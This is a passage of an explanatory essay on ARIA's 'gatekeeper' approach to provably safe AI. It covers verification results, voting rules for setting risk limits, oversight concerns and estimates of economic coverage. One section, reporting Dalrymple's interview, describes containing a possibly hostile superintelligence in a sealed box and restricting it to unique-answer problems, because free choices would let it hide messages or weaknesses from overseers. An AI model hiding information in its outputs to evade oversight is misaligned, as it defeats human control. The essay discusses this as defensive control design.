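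Berrang and colleagues' prototype proved, for example, that a device asking for a network address never waits indefinitely. The largest version had about two million possible states. Producing the proof took about 25 minutes and checking it took three. The method for systems of this size works only if simple linear rules describe the system. It ran out of memory on a scheduler with about 1,200 states because that proof had too many separate conditions. The researchers leave systems that involve chance or continuous physical quantities to later work, so the prototype cannot yet handle a power grid.

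Researchers outside the programme have gone further with neural networks, though on a narrower question. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove that a secret network with 2.9 million parameters gives the same answer when one given input changes slightly. A hospital could use this to show that a typing error in a patient's symptoms wouldn't change the predicted risk. The proof takes five minutes to produce and ten seconds to check. It covers only inputs close to that one, whereas a grid regulator would want to know about every situation in the world model.

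Three of the other teams have fewer public results. Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute are trying to build a research field around better formal models of society. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation works on public deliberation about specifications, and Alex Petropoulos works on how organisations developing advanced AI should govern themselves. Neither Ovadya nor Petropoulos appears to have published results from the ARIA projects. Petropoulos was at the Centre for Future Generations, whose advanced AI work has since moved to an organisation called Arq, according to the Centre's *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*. It is unclear whether his project moved too. The published results are therefore mostly mathematical and legal, although public deliberation was central to the original plan.

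### Three groups choose a blackout limit

The sixth team, led by Markus Brill, studies how to combine people's preferences. An invented example shows why the choice of method matters.

Suppose 100 people must choose a setting for a gatekept grid controller. Forty-five are on tight budgets and would each lose £400 in a major blackout. Another 40 run small businesses and would lose £800 each. The remaining 15 depend on medical equipment at home and value their loss at £8,000 each. The last three columns add each person's extra bill to their expected yearly loss from blackouts, so lower figures are better.

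| Setting | Yearly chance of a blackout | Extra on the bill | Tight budget | Small business | Medical equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | £0 | £16 | £32 | £320 |
| B | 2% | £10 | £18 | £26 | £170 |
| C | 1% | £20 | £24 | £28 | £100 |
| D | 0.5% | £40 | £42 | £44 | £80 |
| Present system | 3% | £40 | £52 | £64 | £280 |

In a median vote, everyone names a favourite and the middle one wins. The people on tight budgets choose A, the businesses choose B and the people with medical equipment choose D. If the 100 people line up from the riskiest choice to the safest, the two in the middle both want B, so the limit is 2 per cent.

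The mathematician John Nash proposed a bargaining rule that instead picks the option with the largest product of the groups' gains, compared with what they would get if they failed to agree. Here, failing to agree means keeping the present system. Setting A is out because it would leave the people with medical equipment worse off than they are now. For the two leading options, the products are:

B: 34 × 38 × 110 = 142,120

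C: 28 × 36 × 180 = 181,440

The bargaining rule therefore sets the limit at 1 per cent. This also costs less, at an average of £37 per person against £44 under B. B wins the median vote despite its higher cost because the vote doesn't take into account how much each person stands to lose. B would still win if the people with medical equipment stood to lose ten times as much.

But the bargaining result is fragile. If the present system added £20 to bills instead of £40, the rule would choose B, because the people on tight budgets would have less to gain from a deal. It would also choose B if it weighted the groups by size. The businesses, which slightly prefer B, could also get it by claiming that blackouts cost them nothing. In the median vote, no group in this example could gain by lying about its favourite.

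Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, who include Brill, ask which options society should permit at all, leaving the final choice until later. Each person ranks the options and marks the acceptable ones. Their most complete rule applies three tests:

1. At least half the people must accept an option.
2. A minority can block the options it likes least, provided it finds them unacceptable. A group of *s* people out of *n* can block up to a share *s*/(*n* − *s*) of all the options, whatever the others want.
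3. If everyone accepts at least one option, any option that somebody rejects is out.

Suppose each person accepts any setting that is better for them than the present system. Only the 15 people with medical equipment reject A, and it would take 21 to block the worst of four settings. A still fails the third test, because everyone accepts B, C and D. The rule therefore permits a limit of 0.5, 1 or 2 per cent, and a median vote or a bargain could then choose among these.

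Dong and colleagues tried several rules on five datasets, including people's rankings of AI-written answers to ethical questions and their views on who should have priority for a kidney transplant. In 50 of the 319 cases about AI answers and 37 of the 60 about kidneys, simple majority approval let through an option that a minority should have been able to block. The rule that combines the first two tests never did, but this was mathematically guaranteed, so the more useful finding is how often majority approval failed.

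They assume that people answer truthfully. Their rule also gives power to whoever lists the options, who would probably be engineers. If the grid operator added a fifth setting with an 8 per cent chance of a blackout and a small discount, A would no longer be the worst option, and blocking it would take 29 people instead of 21.

### What an obedient system takes away

Even a fair vote on the specification would leave the problem of stewardship unsolved. In his thesis, Ammann asks whether institutions can adopt these tools "without losing the channels through which humans currently keep those institutions broadly aligned" with people's interests. These channels include elections, courts and an organisation's need for willing staff.

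Suppose a water company has to ration supplies in a drought. Today, an engineer who sees that closing a valve will cut off a care home can leave the valve open, complain to a manager or call a newspaper. A gatekept controller would close the valve if its specification allowed it to. The company would also employ fewer engineers, so fewer people could object. The industry would still have plenty of people who knew how to run a water network by hand if only one company did this, but if every company did, those skills could disappear within a generation, and it would be hard to go back.

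An AI that followed the law, as O'Keefe proposes, would partly replace the engineer, because it would refuse an illegal order. But cutting off the care home's water might be legal, and then only a person or a better specification would prevent it.

### Is a written rule easier to fight?

The best reply to this worry is that people can challenge a written specification more easily than an AI model's behaviour. If a general-purpose model rationed the water, the care home might have to collect hundreds of decisions to show a pattern, and the company could answer that it had since updated the model. With a gatekeeper, the home's lawyers could point to a line in the specification and ask who had approved it.

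Winning a change to a specification would also have more effect than winning a change to an AI company's rules for its models, because training a model on a rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. If a court ordered the water company to change its specification, the controller would need a new certificate before it could go back into use.

This reply works well for a simple limit, such as a 2 per cent chance of a blackout, but less well for the world model behind it. The specification might require that no vulnerable customer go without water for more than four hours, while the world model relies on a three-year-old register of who is vulnerable. Even with a valid proof and a generous limit, a care home that opened last year would have no protection. Ammann wants tools that show people such hidden assumptions. Until those tools work well, the care home might learn that the register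 was out of date only when it lost its water supply.

Secrecy could make such faults harder to find. In the Birmingham scheme the specification is public, so people can challenge it without seeing the system. But the description of the system is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it leaves out something important. Berrang and colleagues also warn that a specification could reveal too much about a secret system, which gives companies a reason to keep their specifications vague.

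A challenge also needs somebody with the power to order a change. For water or electricity in Britain, that could be the regulator or a court. But neither could easily rule that the country had accepted too much risk in its water supply in exchange for a safer grid. Only the government or Parliament could settle that, and they would face more of these trade-offs as gatekeepers covered more sectors.

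## How much of the economy would gatekeepers govern?

Under the 2024 plan, gatekeepers would have covered every superhuman AI system while the agreement lasted. But they might have covered only about a tenth of the economy, measured by the share of GDP that came from those systems' work.

Suppose the United States and China had agreed to use superhuman AI only with gatekeepers, and the only certified uses so far were their two power grids. Gatekeepers would cover 100 per cent of the superhuman AI systems in use, since none would be in use anywhere else. They would cover only a tiny share of the economic value AI could create, because the same AI could have done valuable work in medicine, software and finance. They would also cover only a small share of GDP. The rule wouldn't apply to ordinary chatbots.

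| Measure | 2024 plan | 2026 plan | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the most capable AI systems | All superhuman systems, until defences were ready | No requirement | No requirement |
| Share of unconstrained AI's value | More than 5% | No target | Unmeasured, probably close to zero |
| Share of GDP | No target | No target | Close to zero for gatekept controllers |

Ammann's 2026 thesis sets no target on any of these measures and leaves adoption to whoever finds the tools useful. The entries for today rest partly on ARIA's first-phase teams, none of which has reported a gatekept system in production. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 AI companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. A company can follow such a plan without proving anything about its model. Most such safety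 measures are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have started to write some of them into law.

The 2024 thesis gives no figure for the share of GDP that gatekeepers would govern, but its wording suggests a large one. Dalrymple excluded only advertising and a few similar fields, which leaves most of the economy. Two years later, he gave a much smaller figure for a stricter kind of gatekeeper.

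### Problems with only one right answer

Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution in July 2026 that roughly 5 to 12 per cent of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify so tightly that only one answer would be correct. The host had asked him what the world could safely do with superintelligence if it had to pause. He proposed keeping the AI in a sealed container, which he thinks could hold it for another 20 or 30 years, and giving it only problems with unique answers. People would also have to be able to audit the definition of a hazard in each field where they used the AI.

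The unique answer is meant to stop a hostile AI from hiding anything in its choice. A choice among N permitted answers can carry up to log₂ N bits of information. A design that left 1,000 yes-or-no details open could therefore carry 1,000 bits, enough for a hidden message of about 125 characters or for a weakness that only the AI knew about. With only one permitted answer, the choice carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The AI could still refuse to answer, but Dalrymple regards that as harmless.

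His example is a protective mask. Engineers would specify its cost, weight and efficiency, but many designs would meet those requirements. So they would add a ranked list of perhaps 50 tie-breakers, such as the smoothest shape and the most uniform curvature, most of which wouldn't matter to anyone. The AI would have to return a design with a proof that it is the single best one under the whole list.

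Two identical gas plants on a power grid might be able to meet tonight's demand at the same cost. A rule that the plant with the lower number runs first would break the tie. Proving that the whole schedule is the best possible is much harder. An ordinary gatekeeper needs only a proof that the schedule keeps the grid within its limits, so, unlike the strict version, it would accept a schedule that cost £1 more than the cheapest.

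Dalrymple's range of 5 to 12 per cent is therefore a technical upper limit for the strict version. Ordinary gatekeepers accept any answer that meets the specification, so they might reach tasks outside the range. Even for tasks within it, somebody would still have to write and audit each specification, and a customer would have to want the result. Dalrymple said a significant part of the economy could work this way "in principle, if there were enough time". He didn't explain how he arrived at the range or present it as a forecast of adoption.

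The range starts at the 5 per cent minimum in his 2024 thesis and stops short of the 16.9 per cent in its worked example. But those two figures are shares of unconstrained AI's value, which can differ greatly from shares of GDP. Let *s* be the share of GDP that comes from covered tasks, and let *g* and *h* be the percentage gains that AI would bring to covered tasks and to everything else. If gatekept AI does the covered tasks as well as unconstrained AI would, its share of AI's value is

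α₀ = *sg* / (*sg* + (1 − *s*)*h*)

At the top of Dalrymple's range, *s* = 12 per cent, gatekept AI would deliver only about 4 per cent of AI's value if AI raised output by 10 per cent in covered tasks and 30 per cent elsewhere. That is below the 2024 minimum. If the two gains were swapped, gatekept AI would deliver 29 per cent.

### Five British industries

In the same interview, Dalrymple called it "spookily fortunate" that many well-defined problems lie in critical infrastructure. He mentioned power grids, supply chains, aerospace and the manufacture of biological drugs. Readers can therefore compare his estimate with official figures for these industries.

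Statisticians usually measure an industry by its gross value added (GVA), which is the value of what it produces minus the goods and services it uses up in production. The GVA of all industries, plus net taxes on products, equals GDP. The last two columns below are illustrations.

| Industry | Share of UK GVA | A task that might suit a gatekeeper | Work outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2.7% (2025) | Deciding which plants run | Building lines, sending bills |
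| Water, sewerage and waste | 1.3% (published 2021) | Running pumps and treatment works | Mending pipes, emptying bins |
| Transport and storage | 3.3% (published 2021) | Setting railway signals | Loading, maintenance, helping passengers |
| Telecommunications | About 1.7% (2024) | Sharing out network capacity | Laying cable, selling contracts |
| Manufacturing | 8.6% (2024) | Controlling a chemical process | Product design, marketing |

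The energy share comes from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK Energy in Brief 2026* (2026) and includes oil and gas extraction. The manufacturing share comes from the Office for National Statistics' *Blue Book 2026* (2026). The water and transport figures are less reliable because they come from Eurostat data in a blog post, *Every Number Counts* (2021).

techUK's *DSIT publishes Advanced Connectivity Technologies sector study* puts the gross value added of telecommunications at £43.2 billion in 2024. That is about 1.7 per cent of the £2,497 billion that ONS's *The industrial analysis* gives for the whole economy in 2023. The telecoms figure covers companies registered in Britain and may include some of their business abroad, so the true share could be lower.

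Together the five industries produce about 17.5 per cent of GVA, if oil refining, which belongs to both energy and manufacturing, is counted only once. For Dalrymple's 5 to 12 per cent to come entirely from these industries, tasks with unique answers would have to generate about 30 to 70 per cent of their GVA. The upper figure is hard to believe because so much of their work is repairs, sales and manual labour.

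Other industries also have tasks with one right answer, such as calculating a payroll or a tax bill. Services, including transport and telecommunications, made up 81.2 per cent of GVA in 2024. If such tasks generated a fifth of the value in the five industries and a twentieth in the remaining services, the total would be about 7 per cent, well within Dalrymple's range. Both fractions are invented, and official statistics can't confirm them because they classify businesses by industry and don't record which tasks have one right answer. The range is plausible, but so are figures well below it.

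Dalrymple also didn't say which country's GDP he meant. A country with more factories than Britain would have a larger share of its economy in the industries he named.

### What a sector's size leaves out

A sector's size usually overstates what a gatekeeper in it would control. A certified grid controller would decide which power plants run, but it wouldn't build new ones, repair storm damage or answer customers' calls. DESNZ reports that energy companies invested £31.6 billion in 2025, with 76 per cent, or about £24 billion, going into electricity. The controller's certificate would cover none of those investment decisions. Roughly 107,000 people worked in the electricity industry that year, and very few of them balanced the grid.

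Even the boundaries between sectors are unreliable for this purpose. The ONS assigns each business to an industry by its main activity, and it recently found that service companies, such as shops that make food, produce a substantial proportion of Britain's manufactured goods. In 2023, 8.4 per cent of all output was products outside a business's usual line of work. If a supermarket used a gatekeeper on its bakery's production line, the bread would count towards retail output.

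Measuring by output rather than gross value added also makes manufacturing's share of the British economy about half as large again, at 13.1 per cent instead of 8.6, because factories buy so many materials from other businesses. A controller in a car plant handles the steel that the plant buys, but the plant contributes only the value it adds to that steel, so there is a case for either measure.

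Price changes can also alter measured coverage when the use of gatekeepers stays the same. The energy industries' share of GVA was 10.4 per cent in 1982, 3.1 per cent in 2024 and 2.7 per cent in 2025. If every energy company had used gatekeepers throughout 2024 and 2025, their contribution to coverage, measured by share of GVA, would have fallen by about an eighth in a year. A gatekeeper that made electricity cheaper could reduce its own measured coverage.

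However, more of the economy depends on electricity than the size of the industry suggests. In 2025, homes used 35 per cent of Britain's electricity and industry used 28 per cent. Services, farming and public administration together used 32 per cent, and transport used the rest. A long blackout would stop much of the work in all of them, so each would benefit from a guarantee against one.

Using electricity from the grid doesn't place a business's activities under the grid's gatekeeper. A bank relies on the grid to run its computers, but the grid's certificate wouldn't limit what the bank's AI did with customers' money. Everyone who uses electricity benefits from the guarantee, but counting them doesn't measure how much AI activity has to meet a specification.

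One grid controller could therefore have any of these four figures attached to it:

| What to count | Result |
|---|---|
| The saving, if the controller cut the balancing bill by a tenth | 0.01% of GDP |
| The whole balancing bill | 0.1% of GDP |
| The value added by the electricity industry | 1.5% of GVA |
| All activity that uses mains electricity | Nearly the whole economy |

The figure to compare with Dalrymple's range lies somewhere between the second and third. Dispatch helps generate the industry's value, and its contribution is larger than the cost of correcting the market's schedule. But not all the value produced by the industry's engineers, builders and sales staff can be attributed to dispatch.

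### From single savings to a share of GDP

Britain's GDP was about £3.1 trillion in the year to September 2026. Alliance News' *UK GDP growth for 2025 revised up to 1.4% from 1.3%* (2026) gives the current account deficit in the last quarter of 2025 as £18.4 billion, or 2.4 per cent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about £767 billion that quarter. GDP then grew by 1.5, 0.8 and 1.4 per cent in the next three quarters, before adjusting for inflation (ONS, 2026). The four quarters add up to £3.12 trillion, give or take about 2 per cent because the 2.4 per cent figure is rounded.

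Dalrymple's 5 to 12 per cent would then be roughly £155 billion to £375 billion a year. In its two theses, ARIA looks for applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year each. At £300 million each, reaching the bottom of the range would take more than 500 applications, and reaching the top would take about 1,250.

Ammann's thesis lists 39 examples of possible domains, from cryptographic libraries to routing patients through hospitals. If each were worth £300 million a year, together they would be worth £11.7 billion a year, or 0.4 per cent of GDP. Some could be worth far more. ARIA estimated that a robust defence against cyberattacks would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide.

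However, these sums compare savings with output. A saving measures how much better a new controller is than the old one, not how much activity it governs. If a controller cuts the cost of running a factory from £100 million to £99 million, it saves £1 million but governs a process that costs £99 million to run.

The electricity industry offers a rough way to convert savings into the share of the economy that gatekeepers would govern. If Britain's total gross value added has grown by about a tenth since 2023, the industry adds around £40 billion of value a year. This is consistent with the £50.1 billion that the CBI, a business lobby group, estimated in 2025 for a wider sector that includes gas supply. A controller that cut the balancing bill by a tenth would save about £310 million, or 0.8 per cent of the industry's value added. If each application oversaw an industry of that size and saved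 a similar amount, about four would cover 5 per cent of GDP, and about nine would cover 12 per cent.

The number of applications needed for 12 per cent could be anywhere from nine to more than a thousand. The low figure counts everything the electricity industry does as governed by its dispatcher, which greatly overstates the dispatcher's reach. Few other industries have anything like a national control room. Britain has thousands of factories and hospitals, and many would need their own world models. The true number depends mainly on how much activity a team can cover with one model.

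### How much AI use could have a specification?

GDP includes a great deal of work that involves no AI, so another useful measure is the share of AI use that gatekeepers could cover. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and the number has grown since. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while the rate is probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures don't measure what people use AI for, so a person who asks for a recipe and a company that designs a chip may each count once.

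The Office for National Statistics (ONS) reports that computer programming and consultancy has contributed more to Britain's growth in 2026 than any other industry. Its output rose by 4.4 per cent in the third quarter, and many of the companies with the largest increases in turnover work on AI or cloud computing, though the ONS can't say exactly how much of the increase AI caused. In the same quarter, output fell by 2.1 per cent in electricity and gas supply and by 1.5 per cent in water and waste.

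This evidence doesn't measure how much AI each industry uses, but it suggests that AI's commercial importance lies much more in software than in control rooms. That increases gatekeepers' potential coverage when measured by AI's value, because a proof checker can examine a program but not most advice or conversation.

Estimating the total requires a breakdown by task, which these figures don't provide. The following example uses invented shares to show which assumptions matter.

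| Kind of use | Share of AI's value | Part with a checkable specification | Part of that where a proof is worth its cost | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | 40% | 50% | 20% | 4% |
| Controlling and planning physical systems | 5% | 60% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Advice, text, images and everything else | 55% | 2% | 50% | 0.6% |

In this example, about 24 per cent of AI's value comes from work that could have a checkable specification, and about 6 per cent from work that gets a proof. These figures depend heavily on software's share of the value. If that share were 10 per cent instead of 40, and other uses made up the difference, the first figure would fall to about 10 per cent and the second to about 3 per cent. Software's share could easily be that low if one counted conversations instead of money, because a single programming job may be worth as much as thousands of casual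 questions.

Most of the covered 6 per cent also consists of proofs about programs, and these proofs do not limit the AI that wrote them. Counting only AI whose actions in the physical world must meet a safety specification reduces the example's total to 1.5 per cent.

Three scenarios follow from these measures. Gatekeepers could spread to a few industries that want them, ARIA's current plan could put proven software into most infrastructure, or governments could return to the 2024 idea of an agreement. The percentages are illustrative, and the first two scenarios could happen together.

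### Voluntary niches

In the first scenario, operators buy gatekept controllers for uses where unreliability has kept AI out. Everyone else uses ordinary AI, and none of the leading general-purpose models needs a certificate. If gatekeepers ran the main control tasks in the whole electricity industry, half of water and waste, and a tenth of manufacturing, they would operate in businesses that produce about 3 per cent of Britain's GVA, but would govern only part of what those businesses do. Ten applications that each saved £300 million a year would together save about 0.1 per cent of GDP.

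This scenario assumes that ordinary AI stays too unreliable for such work, or at least that regulators and insurers think so. It also assumes that a world model costs less to build and audit than the controller saves. This second assumption is more likely to hold for a national grid than for a single water company, unless several water companies can share most of a model.

The clearest early sign that gatekeepers could spread would be an operator renewing its certificate with its own money after a research grant ran out. A second grid operator adapting the first one's world model in a fraction of the time would be just as encouraging, because it would show that costs fall as more operators use the method. A bad sign would be a railway or grid operator putting an uncertified AI in charge after a few years of good test results, because other operators might then see no reason to pay for a proof.

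### Verified infrastructure

ARIA's current plan leads to the second scenario, in which proven software becomes normal in phones, firewalls, operating systems and chips. Nearly every business in the country could come to rely on at least one proven component. Coverage measured by devices would be very high, even though none of the most capable AI systems might be covered. Measured by AI's economic value, coverage in the example above would be about 4 per cent, all of it from proofs about software.

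For gatekeepers to govern much of the economy, AI would have to make proofs easy to maintain as well as to produce, since a popular program changes every few weeks and each change can break its proof. Buyers would need to replace old systems that still work. Someone would also have to maintain the open-source tools once ARIA's funding ends in 2027.

ARIA's red-team reports could provide the first evidence, especially if skilled attackers with AI help failed to break any property that a blue team had proved. Stronger evidence would be a large component whose proofs were still valid after a year of ordinary updates by its usual developers. Governments and phone makers might then demand machine-checked proofs from their suppliers. If attackers turned from software flaws to stolen passwords and bribed employees, that would suggest the proofs were working.

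Verified software could also help make gatekept control possible, because a certified grid controller needs a trustworthy computer to run on. One sign of this would be a company using ARIA's tools to model a physical process and certify the AI running it. If the tools remained popular only with software engineers, the share of AI's decisions that gatekeepers check would stay close to zero, however many devices contained proven code.

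### Exclusive use by agreement

In the third scenario, the leading powers agree to use superhuman AI only with gatekeepers, the outcome hoped for in the 2024 thesis. Gatekeepers would then cover all superhuman AI in the countries that kept the agreement. If those countries insisted on unique answers, the tasks open to superhuman AI would produce at most 5 to 12 per cent of GDP by Dalrymple's estimate, or £155 billion to £375 billion a year in Britain. A looser rule that allowed any provably safe answer could raise that limit. Less capable AI would remain legal in the rest of the economy, so most people might notice little difference in the AI they used.

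Gatekeepers would govern much less of the economy in the early years, while people were still writing the specifications. Dalrymple estimated that auditing the scientific models alone could occupy as many as hundreds of thousands of scientists. Under an agreement that began with only a few certified uses, governments would have to give up almost all the benefits of superhuman AI at first, when their patience would matter most.

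This scenario also requires a way to detect hidden data centres and a shared sense of danger, which Dalrymple no longer expects without a frightening accident. Governments would have to agree on what counts as superhuman and apply the rule to open-weight models too.

If governments did change course, the signs would include American and Chinese inspectors in each other's data centres, a shared count of advanced chips, and a law against running AI above a stated level of capability without a certificate. Such a law would also have to apply inside AI companies, because they can use their strongest models for research long before they release a product.

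GDP statistics would be a poor guide to progress in this scenario, because coverage of superhuman AI would reach 100 per cent on the day the agreement took full effect, possibly before anyone had certified any use.
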